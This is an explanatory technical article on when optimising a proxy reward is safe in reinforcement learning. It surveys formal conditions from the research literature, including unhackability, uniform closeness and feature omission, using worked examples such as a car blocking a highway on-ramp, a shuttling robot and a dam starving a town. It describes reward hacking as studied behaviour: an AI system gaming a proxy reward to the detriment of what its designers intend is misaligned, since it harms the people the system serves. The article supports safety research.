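# When a proxy reward is safe to optimise: formal conditions relating it to the true reward

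## What does it mean to optimise a proxy reward safely?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to increase the total score. Designers usually want something that is hard to write down or measure, such as a patient's health, so they train on a stand-in they can compute, called the proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would express what they want. Training on a proxy often works well enough, but sometimes the system learns behaviour that scores high on the proxy and low on the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Over the past few years, they have proposed several mathematical conditions under which reward hacking cannot happen or can do only limited damage.

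The standard example is a traffic simulation from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), in which cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most cars follow a simple model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car in front. A trained system sets the acceleration of the others. The true reward favours short commutes. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed, which sounds like nearly the same thing. Small neural networks trained on this proxy merged onto the road and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

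Some invented figures show how blocking an on-ramp can raise average speed. Suppose ten cars are driving at 30 metres per second on the main road, and one more car merging would slow everybody to 27. If it merges, the average speed of the eleven cars is 27. If it stands still on the ramp, the average is 300 divided by 11, or about 27.3. Blocking the ramp therefore gives a slightly higher average, but the people in the blocked car do not get home. The simulator is working correctly. The proxy fails because higher average speed means shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but not when a car blocks the ramp, which nobody had in mind when choosing the proxy.

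### States, policies and return

To say anything exact about such cases one needs a little notation. A *state* describes the situation at one moment (on the highway, where every car is and how fast it is going). In each state $s$ the system takes an *action* $a$, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function $R$ attaches a number $R(s,a)$ to every state-action pair. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The *return* of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

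$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_0,a_0)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_1,a_1)] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_2,a_2)] + \cdots\Big).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights on the time steps add up to one, so the return is a weighted average of the reward per step. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses this convention. Some papers leave the factor out, which multiplies every return by the same number and doesn't change how policies compare.

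Take a robot with two rooms, A and B, and two actions, stay and cross. It starts in A, and $\gamma$ is one half, so the time steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A robot that crosses to B at once and settles there spends the first step on the pair (A, cross), with weight 1/2, and all the later ones on (B, stay), whose weights also add up to 1/2. These two numbers are its *occupancy measure*: the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair,

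$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Now let the true reward be 2 for staying in A, 0 for crossing from A, 8 for staying in B and 9 for crossing back from B. The proxy is the same except that it gives 18 for crossing back. Three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | A, stay | A, cross | B, stay | B, cross | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
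| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Settle in B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 3 | 6 |

The last two columns need no simulation. Multiply each occupancy by the reward for that pair and add up: the shuttling robot's true return is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 9 = 3. This works in general, because the expected reward at step $t$ is the sum over all pairs of the probability of the pair times its reward, and one may add over time before adding over pairs. The result is

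$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

So return is linear in occupancy, and a policy's occupancies are all we need to know about it to compute its return under any given reward function.

The environment determines which lists of occupancies are achievable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, the achievable lists form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies (those that never randomise). In the two-room case the shape is a triangle with the table's three policies at its corners, and randomising policies fill in the rest. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin at every step in A to decide whether to cross, and settles in B once there, has occupancies 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. That point lies on the edge between "stay in A" and "settle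 in B", and its true return of 10/3 lies between theirs.

A reward function defines the direction on this shape in which return rises fastest, and optimising it means going as far in that direction as the shape allows. Comparing a proxy with a true reward therefore means comparing two directions over the same set of points. Moving from "stay in A" to "settle in B" raises both returns by 2. Moving from "settle in B" to "shuttle" raises the proxy return by another 2 but lowers the true return by 1. Whether the proxy is safe also depends on the shape. If the door between the rooms opened only from A, the "shuttle" corner would disappear and the same proxy would be harmless.

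### Differences that change nothing

Two reward functions can look quite unlike and still rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant is the obvious case. A less obvious one is *potential shaping*, which goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, the state's potential, and add to the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ the term

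$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any run of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the discounted sum of the added terms is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots$$

Each potential after the first appears twice, equally discounted but with opposite signs, so these terms cancel and leave $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant, $-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$.

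If room A has a potential of 20 and room B a potential of 0, shaping changes the true rewards of 2, 0, 8 and 9 to −8, −20, 8 and 19. Leaving A now earns an immediate reward of −20, but "settle in B" is still the best policy, because the three returns go from 2, 4 and 3 to −8, −6 and −7, each exactly 10 lower. Shaping changed three of the four rewards by 10 or more without changing the best policy, whereas the proxy differed from the true reward in only one entry, by 9, and made the wrong policy optimal. The size of the differences between two reward functions is therefore a poor guide to whether one can safely replace the other.

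According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and a third change that moves reward between the possible next states while keeping its average the same. This third change matters only when rewards depend on the next state.

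### What a safety condition has to fix

A proxy that ranks all policies as the true reward does is safe to optimise, but few people can expect to have one. Any weaker condition must specify which proxies it allows, which policies the optimiser may reach (or how strongly it may optimise), and what counts as failure.

A definition of reward hacking needs to limit which rewards count as proxies. Suppose the designers trained on minus the true reward. Optimisation would raise the proxy and push the true return as low as it can go, which fits the loose description of reward hacking. It still seems wrong to call this a hacked proxy, because minus the true reward was never a stand-in for anything, whereas average speed in the highway case was a sensible choice. If it counted, every true reward (except one that gives all policies the same return) would trivially have a hackable proxy, and a designer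 would learn nothing from knowing that hackable proxies exist. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers come up with proxies, and requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under some base policy, a known way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. Average speed meets this requirement, since in ordinary traffic it goes up when commute times go down. Minus the true reward has a correlation of −1 and is excluded. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) interprets the requirement in the same way, as restricting the definition to reasonable targets for optimisation.

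How much optimisation to allow is a separate question, because a flawed proxy does no harm until training reaches policies that exploit the flaw. In the two-room example, training that started from "stay in A" and stopped at "settle in B" would only have helped. A condition can cover every possible policy, a short list of policies, or only those within some distance of a starting point.

Even for the two-room robot, whether the proxy has failed depends on which candidate definition of failure is used. Optimising the proxy leads to shuttling, which has a true return of 3. Under the strictest definition, a proxy fails if any change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and switching from settling in B to shuttling does both. Regret, the true return lost relative to the best achievable policy, is 1, which is half the difference in true return between the best and worst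 policies. If shuttling is compared with a base policy instead, the result depends on the base, because shuttling has a higher true return than staying in A but a lower one than settling in B.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise all three standards in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. A policy can have high regret and still do people a lot of good. We can't infer from the existence of a reversal how good or bad the trained policy will be. The base policy can be chosen freely, so a policy that does worse than a very good base policy isn't necessarily harmful, and a single threshold doesn't distinguish a policy slightly worse than the base from one that is far worse. They prefer to use two reference points: the value people get if nobody deploys the system, and the much lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They measure how catastrophic performance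 is by how far it has dropped from the first value towards the second. A robot that knocks over a vase causes only a very small drop.

The complaint about scale seems right, and it applies to any pass-or-fail definition. The complaint about the free choice of base policy has less force when that policy is whatever people would otherwise use. For highway driving, Laidlaw and colleagues use typical human driving as the base policy. Replacing human drivers with a system that does worse is a real loss, whatever the best possible policy could achieve.

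The main conditions combine these choices in different ways. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards unhackable if no switch between policies in a given set raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other, however far optimisation goes. Under uniform closeness, the proxy must stay within a small margin of the true reward on every state-action pair, optimisation is unlimited, and the outcome is measured by regret. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, let the proxy omit some features that the true reward depends on, and compare the result of optimising it with no optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues assume a known limit on the angle between the proxy and true reward directions, stop training early, and count a fall in true return during optimisation as failure.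 Laidlaw and colleagues allow any proxy that correlates with the true reward on the state-action pairs a base policy visits, penalise the new policy for moving away from the base policy, and count it as failure if the new policy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

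## Can a proxy be safe however it is optimised?

The most demanding of these conditions is the unhackability of Skalse, Howe and colleagues. To state it exactly, fix an environment and a set $\Pi$ of policies that training might reach. A true reward $R$ and a proxy $\tilde R$ are *hackable* on $\Pi$ if it contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi',\tilde R) > J(\pi,\tilde R)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi',R) < J(\pi,R).$$

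If it contains no such policies, the pair is *unhackable*. Both inequalities are strict, so a switch between policies that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged does not make the pair hackable. The definition is also symmetric, because swapping both the two rewards and the two policies gives the same condition.

Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Two rewards are *equivalent* on $\Pi$ if they put its policies in the same order, ties included, so equivalent rewards are always unhackable. A reward is *trivial* on $\Pi$ if it gives every policy there the same return, which makes it unhackable with any other reward. Unhackability is therefore not transitive, since a non-trivial reward and its negative are each unhackable with a constant reward but not with each other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

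### A robot that cleans three rooms

Designers often leave a term out of a reward or ignore small differences between outcomes, and either can seem harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues illustrate both with a cleaning robot. The robot can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a fixed amount for each room it cleans, so three numbers describe a reward and there are eight possible selections of rooms, from none to all.

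Suppose the true reward is the number of clean rooms out of three, written [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the third room, and the proxy [1, 0, 0] leaves out the second and third.

| Proxy return | Possible true returns, proxy [1, 1, 0] | Possible true returns, proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | – |

In the middle column, the ranges meet only at their endpoints, so raising the proxy return never lowers the true return, and [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. The ranges for [1, 0, 0] overlap, which makes it hackable. For example, a robot that switches from cleaning the second and third rooms to cleaning only the first raises its proxy return from 0 to 1, while its true return falls from 2 to 1.

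Now suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 1] but the rooms differ in importance. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the best single room is worth 2 and the worst pair of rooms is worth 2.5, so cleaning more rooms is always better and the proxy is unhackable. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], the third room is worth more than the other two together. Cleaning those two instead of the third raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5.

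Counting rooms when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] is a *simplification*, a proxy that only erases distinctions. Policies that tie under the true reward must still tie under the proxy, no strict preference may reverse, and at least one strict preference must become a tie. Here the eight selections have eight different true returns, which the proxy merges into four levels. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1] because it also adds a distinction. It ranks cleaning only the first room above cleaning only the third, although the two are equally good under the true reward.

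All of this holds only if the robot never randomises. Suppose it can also toss a coin, clean the first room on heads and do nothing on tails. The coin toss has a true return of 0.5 and a return of 0.5 under the proxy [1, 1, 0]. Cleaning only the third room has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Switching from the third room to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy return but halves the true one, so the proxy is hackable when the robot can randomise.

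### The impossibility theorem

The coin example reflects a more general result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if the two rewards are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial.

The proof relies mainly on return being linear in occupancy. It also needs a policy whose occupancy can be moved slightly in every direction, and any policy that gives every action some probability in every state will do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the occupancies of such policies form an open set within the flat space that contains all achievable occupancies, so a small ball of that space around each of them is also achievable. They argue that occupancies change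 continuously with the policy and also determine it, since dividing the occupancy of a state-action pair by the total occupancy of its state gives the probability of the action. The set of policies and the flat space have the same dimension, and a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. For the two-room robot, the flat space is a plane and the open set is the inside of the triangle.

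Each reward now becomes an arrow in this flat space, pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest. A trivial reward has an arrow of length zero. If neither reward is trivial, scale both arrows to length one and call them $u$ for the true reward and $\tilde u$ for the proxy, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Starting from a policy that gives every action some probability, take a small step in the direction $d = \tilde u - u$. Per unit of $d$, the scaled returns change by

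$$\tilde u\cdot d = 1-\cos\theta \quad\text{(proxy)},\qquad u\cdot d = \cos\theta-1\quad\text{(true)}.$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, the proxy return goes up and the true return goes down, so the pair is hackable. If $\theta$ is zero, one arrow is a positive multiple of the other. Then there are constants $c > 0$ and $b$ such that $J(\pi,\tilde R) = c\,J(\pi,R) + b$ for every policy $\pi$, so the two rewards are equivalent.

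The argument applies however small the angle is, as the two-room robot illustrates. Its true reward for crossing back from B is 9. Suppose the proxy gives $x$ instead and agrees with the true reward everywhere else. Staying in A and settling in B keep their returns of 2 and 4, and shuttling has a proxy return of $x/3$, so any $x$ between 6 and 12 puts the three deterministic policies in the correct order. But suppose $x = 10.5$ and the robot starts with the earlier policy of tossing a coin at every step in A and settling in B once there. That policy has a true return of 10/3, and its proxy return is the same because it never crosses back. Switching from it to shuttling raises the proxy return from 3.33 to 3.5 but lowers the true return from 3.33 to 3. If the robot may randomise, the proxy is safe only when $x = 9$.

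### Looking only at nearly optimal policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that it does not help to require the proxy to be right only for policies with nearly the best return. Their theorem holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, and for any positive $\varepsilon$ the policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best return form such a set. This is because an optimal policy can be altered so that it takes every other action with a tiny probability. Return changes continuously, so if the alteration is small enough, the altered policy and all policies close to it lose less than $\varepsilon$. The step along $d$ then fits inside that neighbourhood. Restricting attention to nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action in each state with probability of at least 99%, fails for the same reason.

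When the proxy and the true reward rank two nearly optimal policies in opposite orders, the possible loss depends on which reward the policies are nearly optimal for. If it is the true reward, switching between them loses at most $\varepsilon$ of true return by definition, so the pair of rewards is hackable only in a technical sense. Designers who train on a proxy will more often have policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, and the loss from switching between those can be large. Suppose $x = 12$ in the two-room example, so that settling in B and shuttling both have the highest proxy return, 4. A robot whose occupancies are 99% those of settling in B and 1% those of staying in A has a return of 3.98 under both rewards. Switching from this policy to shuttling raises the proxy return by 0.02 and lowers the true return by 0.98.

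### What exactly survives

The theorem does not rule out proxies equivalent to the true reward, meaning those that differ from it only by the scaling, shaping and redistribution described earlier. These include proxies that add a constant to every reward, which Skalse and Abate note is a case of potential shaping. If every state has the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$, the shaping term $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ equals $c$ at every step.

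Later papers tend to state the result more narrowly. *Correlated Proxies* states that a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward "up to scaling". The shaped reward for the two-room robot is a counterexample, since it can't be hacked but isn't a multiple of the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues write that a non-trivial proxy guaranteed to be unhackable is impossible, which overlooks equivalent rewards. These errors have little effect on the arguments that rest on them, because a designer needs to have the true reward before shaping it. But they wrongly imply that adding a shaping term to speed up training makes a reward hackable.

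In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward on state-action pairs consists of 400 numbers. Shaping lets the proxy differ freely from the true reward in 100 dimensions, one for each state's potential. In the other 300, the proxy must point in exactly the same direction as the true reward. If a designer estimates the reward from data, any error will almost certainly violate this condition.

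Trivial proxies survive as well, but they are of no use. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, including the worst one.

### Finite sets of policies

The proof fails if the robot has only finitely many policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment, because a finite set does not allow small steps between policies. For finite sets, Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that any true reward has a non-trivial proxy that forms an unhackable pair with it but is not equivalent to it.

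The construction starts with the proxy equal to the true reward and gradually changes it into the negative of the true reward, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Every strict preference is reversed by the end, so at some point two policies that the true reward ranks strictly must tie under the proxy for the first time. The construction stops at this first tie, where a strict preference has become a tie, none has reversed, and the proxy is not trivial. For the two-room robot, the change can begin by raising $x$ from 9. The first tie comes at $x = 12$, where the three deterministic policies have proxy returns of 2, 4 and 4 and true returns of 2, 4 and 3. Any higher $x$ ranks shuttling above settling in B, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. The construction fails if the occupancies of all the policies lie on one line, as they do when there are only two policies, because the proxy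 then cannot reverse without passing through a trivial reward.

A simplification is harder to find because the proxy must also preserve every tie. Whether a non-trivial one exists comes down to counting dimensions. Let $D$ be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the occupancies of all the policies in the set. Group the policies by true return, take the differences between occupancies within each group, and let $k$ be the number of these differences, over all groups, that are linearly independent. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if

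$$k \le D-2.$$

To preserve the ties, the proxy's arrow must be perpendicular to all $k$ differences, which leaves $D-k$ dimensions. The true reward's arrow lies along one of them, and the proxy's arrow can turn away from it without passing through zero only if there is a second.

Three zeros or ones describe each of the cleaning robot's selections of rooms, so $D$ is 3. With the true reward [1, 1.5, 2], no two selections tie, so $k$ is 0 and a simplification exists, such as the room count. With the true reward [1, 1, 1], which is the room count itself, swapping one clean room for another does not change the reward. Two such swaps are independent, so $k$ is 2, and the only simplification is a constant reward.

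These results have limited practical use. During training, a neural network policy usually gives every action some probability, so it is stochastic. Even a designer who will only deploy a deterministic policy can't check the condition by enumerating all such policies, because 100 states and 4 actions give $4^{100}$ of them, a 61-digit number.

### Is the definition too strict?

A proxy is hackable if switching between any two policies raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, however small the loss and even if no training run would make that switch. Suppose the two-room proxy gives 9.03 for crossing back, where the true reward is 9. This proxy is hackable because shuttling has a higher proxy return (3.01) but a lower true return (3) than a mixture of staying in A and settling in B that returns 3.005 under both rewards. But every policy's proxy return is between 0 and 0.01 higher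 than its true return, so a switch that raises the proxy return can't lower the true return by more than 0.01. Optimising this proxy fully also leads to settling in B, which is the best policy under the true reward. Skalse and Abate treat having the same optimal policies as a separate and weaker relation between rewards than having the same ordering of policies, and the weaker relation is enough for an optimiser that always reaches the optimum.

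Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable pair is far from certain to produce hacking. The main difficulty they see is that the definition is symmetric, so it treats a policy with a high true return and a low proxy return the same as the reverse. If such a policy is complicated, training on the proxy is unlikely to find it, just as a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. Simple policies of that kind worry them more, because training might reach one early and lead designers to trust the proxy before the true return falls. They suggest loosening the definition by ignoring reversals in which the true return changes by less than some margin, or by weighting each reversal by the chance that training encounters it.

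In another respect, the definition is too lenient because it ignores ties. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with the true reward [1, 1, 1] over the eight selections of rooms. Yet a robot that cleans all three rooms can stop cleaning the third and keep its proxy return of 2, while its true return drops from 3 to 2. If cleaning takes any effort, the robot will probably stop cleaning that room.

A later measure deals with both complaints. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance $d(R,\tilde R)$ between reward functions. To compute it, one first removes everything that shaping and redistribution can change, then scales both rewards to a common size and measures how far apart they are. They prove that whenever $J(\pi',\tilde R) \ge J(\pi,\tilde R)$,

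$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi',R)\;\le\; U\cdot\Big(\max_{\pi''} J(\pi'',R)-\min_{\pi''} J(\pi'',R)\Big)\cdot d(R,\tilde R),$$

where the constant $U$ depends on the environment but not on the rewards. The left side is the true return lost in a switch to which the proxy does not object, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst true returns. Ties fall under the bound because the condition says "at least as high". There is a matching lower bound, so a small distance is necessary for small losses as well as sufficient. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically, which is the one case, trivial rewards aside, that the impossibility theorem permits. In the version that Skalse and Abate use as their standard, it runs from 0 to 1. A constant proxy is at distance 1/2 from any non-trivial true reward, although the original definition calls that pair unhackable,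 and minus the true reward is at distance 1.

The bound still covers every pair of policies, so it is weak when the distance is large. Two other methods loosen the condition differently: early stopping restricts what the optimiser does, and comparison with a base policy restricts which comparisons count. Liu and colleagues assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and train against the worst true reward consistent with that correlation.

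## Is it enough that the proxy is nearly right everywhere, or leaves out only some features?

The two-room proxy that gives 9.03 for crossing back is hackable but harmless, because its error is so small. This suggests a weaker condition than unhackability, *uniform closeness*. It requires that, for some margin $c$,

$$|\tilde R(s,a)-R(s,a)|\le c\quad\text{for every state-action pair.}$$

Return is a weighted average of rewards, so changing every reward by at most $c$ changes the return by at most $c$. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward and $\tilde\pi$ for the best policy under the proxy. Then

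$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi^*,R)&\le J(\pi^*,\tilde R)+c\\&\le J(\tilde\pi,\tilde R)+c\\&\le J(\tilde\pi,R)+2c.\end{aligned}$$

The first and last lines follow from closeness, and the middle one holds because no policy has a higher proxy return than $\tilde\pi$. Fully optimising the proxy therefore loses at most $2c$ of true return.

If the return leaves out the factor $(1-\gamma)$, the bound becomes $2c/(1-\gamma)$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtain it as a special case of a result that also allows for small errors in the learner's model of the environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step can reduce the return by 2 units out of a possible 100, the same 2% as in the normalised version.

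The factor of two is the best possible. Suppose the two-room proxy gives 3 for staying in A, −1 for crossing, 7 for staying in B and 8 for crossing back. Every entry is wrong by exactly 1, and staying in A ties with settling in B at a proxy return of 3. An optimiser that chooses to stay in A loses 2 in true return. Smaller errors may cause no loss. Settling in B has a true return 1 higher than the next-best deterministic policy, so it stays optimal under any proxy with $c$ below 1/2.

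But the bound can be far larger than the actual loss. The shaped reward for the two rooms differs from the true reward by up to 20, so the bound allows a loss of 40, even though shaping never changes the best policy. Removing such harmless differences before measuring $c$ can tighten the bound. For instance, if a proxy's errors all lie between 0 and $c$, subtracting $c/2$ from every proxy reward reduces the largest possible error to $c/2$, so the loss is at most $c$ rather than $2c$.

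### Planning for the worst reward within the margin

A *reward-robust decision process* has a set of possible reward functions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. If the set contains every reward function within $c$ of the proxy, the worst one lowers each reward by $c$. This lowers every policy's return by exactly $c$ and does not change their ranking, so optimising the proxy already solves the robust problem.

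Robust planning changes behaviour only if the margin varies between pairs. In the original two-room example, the proxy gives 18 for crossing back and the true reward gives 9. Suppose the designers trust every entry except that one, which they think could be too high by as much as 9. In the worst case, shuttling returns 3 and settling in B still returns 4, so a robust planner settles in B. It would do the same for any margin above 6 on that entry.

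Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, connect this with the penalties that many training algorithms put on a policy for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$. They describe how Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence between Robustness and Regularization*, started from a set of possible rewards and derived a penalty from it. Brekelmans and colleagues go the other way, from the penalty to the set. For the usual penalty, the KL divergence (here the average logarithm of $\pi(a|s)/\pi_0(a|s)$ under the new policy), the worst reward in the set is

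$$\tilde R(s,a)-\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)},$$

where $1/\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The policy's return under any reward in the set is at least its penalised return under the proxy. With $\beta = 1$, an action that the policy always takes and the reference takes 1% of the time has a margin of $\log 100$, or about 4.6. An action that it takes only twice as often as the reference has a margin of 0.7. So the penalty does protect against errors in the reward, but only errors of a particular shape and size, and the designers still need some reason to think that theirs fit.

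### Why real proxies are not close everywhere

The highway proxy is far from uniformly close to the true reward. Average speed can only vary between zero and the cars' top speed, but a car blocking the ramp can wait for any length of time. Suppose the true reward at each second is minus the longest time that any car has been waiting. After an hour, the true reward is −3,600 and still falling, while the average speed is still around 27 metres per second, so no finite $c$ bounds the gap between them in every state. Discounting keeps the return finite, since the normalised return is $-\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ if a car waits for ever. But that is −99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and −999 when $\gamma$ is 0.999, so a system that plans further ahead can lose more.

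The designers could instead set a fixed penalty $p$ for each second that a car stands still. This gives a finite margin, but it doesn't help much. If merging is better than blocking by $p$ per step under the true reward, but the proxy ranks blocking higher, the proxy's errors on the two add up to more than $p$. At least one of them exceeds $p/2$, so the bound of $2c$ exceeds $p$ and permits the loss that the designers wanted to exclude.

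### Leaving features out

Average speed fails as a proxy because it leaves out how long individual cars wait. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such omissions are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts between people are incomplete. Designers don't think of some circumstances, find that others would take too much effort to work out, and don't know how to express still others as a reward a machine can learn from. In one of their examples, which is close to the highway case, designers can fairly easily write a reward for reaching a destination quickly but not one for making room for other drivers.

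A proxy can be right about everything it includes and still be unsafe to optimise because of what it omits. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that an optimiser whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled how this happens. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and the proxy depends on only $J < L$ of them. Any resource that supports an omitted attribute could raise a rewarded one instead, so an optimiser keeps moving resources from omitted attributes to rewarded ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely makes true utility arbitrarily low.

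Skalse and colleagues summarise the assumptions as decreasing marginal utility, where each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, and increasing opportunity cost, where each further unit requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere. Both make the trade-off worse as optimisation continues. For the loss to be unlimited, the omitted attributes must also be able to fall far enough that utility has no lower limit.

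Suppose an automated dam can divide up to 100 units of water a day between two towns. If the upper town gets $x$ units and the lower town gets $y$, the true utility is $\ln x+\ln y$. The designers forget the lower town, so the proxy is $\ln x$. At the start, 40 units go unused.

| Upper town | Lower town | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2.30 | 6.21 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
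| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | −4.61 |

At first the proxy works well, because the dam uses the spare water and reaches the best possible division. After that, any extra water for the upper town has to come from the lower town. Moving it changes true utility at a rate of $1/x-1/y$ per unit. This rate is negative once the upper town has more water, and it has no lower limit as $y$ approaches zero. From the fourth row to the last, the proxy rises by about 0.01 and true utility falls by more than 9. In this example every unit taken from one town reaches the other, so decreasing marginal utility is enough to cause the collapse. If pumping water uphill wasted more of it at higher volumes, the exchange would become even worse.

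A floor under the omitted attribute limits the loss. If the law guarantees the lower town 10 units, the omitted term $\ln y$ can vary by at most $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The bound for uniform closeness then applies, after adding a constant to the proxy, and caps the loss at 2.30. The actual loss is 1.02, the difference between the second and third rows. In general, the loss from omitting a term is at most the range over which optimisation can move that term.

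Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a milder case. A system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, but its evaluators score only some of them. The system also gives partial weight to what the designers want, so it still places some value on the unscored dimensions. Wang and Huang prove that the unscored dimensions never get more effort than they should, and that true value falls below the best achievable.

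If the dam example uses square roots, which have a lowest value of zero, instead of logarithms, an equal division of the water gives a true utility of 14.14. A dam that gives equal weight to the proxy (still the upper town alone) and the true utility sends 80 units to the upper town and 20 to the lower town, for a true utility of 13.42, a loss of 5%. A dam that optimises only the proxy sends everything to the upper town, for a loss of 29%. With logarithms, the same equal weighting would divide the water 67 to 33 and prevent the collapse.

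Wang and Huang also claim that hacking grows without bound as systems gain more tools, because interactions between tools create new dimensions faster than evaluators can cover them. They prove only that the fraction of dimensions covered tends to zero if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Their conclusion that damage grows also relies on distortion increasing as coverage falls, but the earlier proposition they cite for this does not prove it.

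### Remedies for omission

Economists met the same problem in employment contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that paying a teacher a fixed salary can be better than rewarding test scores, because rewarding scores draws effort away from teaching that is harder to measure. They suggest that a self-driving car might likewise need a weaker reward for speed. A weak reward works for teachers because they have other motives, which it does not outweigh. For a system trained on the proxy alone, multiplying the whole reward by one tenth does not change which behaviour is optimal. Weakening the proxy helps only if the training objective also includes something that counteracts it.

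Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. One is to let the reward refer to the full state, so that it can discourage changes to attributes whose value nobody has specified. If the dam must keep the lower town at its initial 50 units, optimisation uses only the spare water and stops at the best division. The designers don't have to know how much the lower town matters, but the controller must be able to measure the town's supply.

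*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) develops a related idea for reinforcement learning. Its method discourages actions that change how well the system could pursue a set of other reward functions. In simple grid environments, the method avoided side effects without anyone specifying what counts as one, even when the other reward functions were random.

The weakness of this remedy is that it may preserve a bad starting point. If the lower town begins with 90 units and the upper town with 10, freezing the lower town's supply keeps true utility at 6.80 when it could rise to 7.82. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a similar objection with a robot that carries boxes past a vase. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, the robot should not give up the delivery to save the vase.

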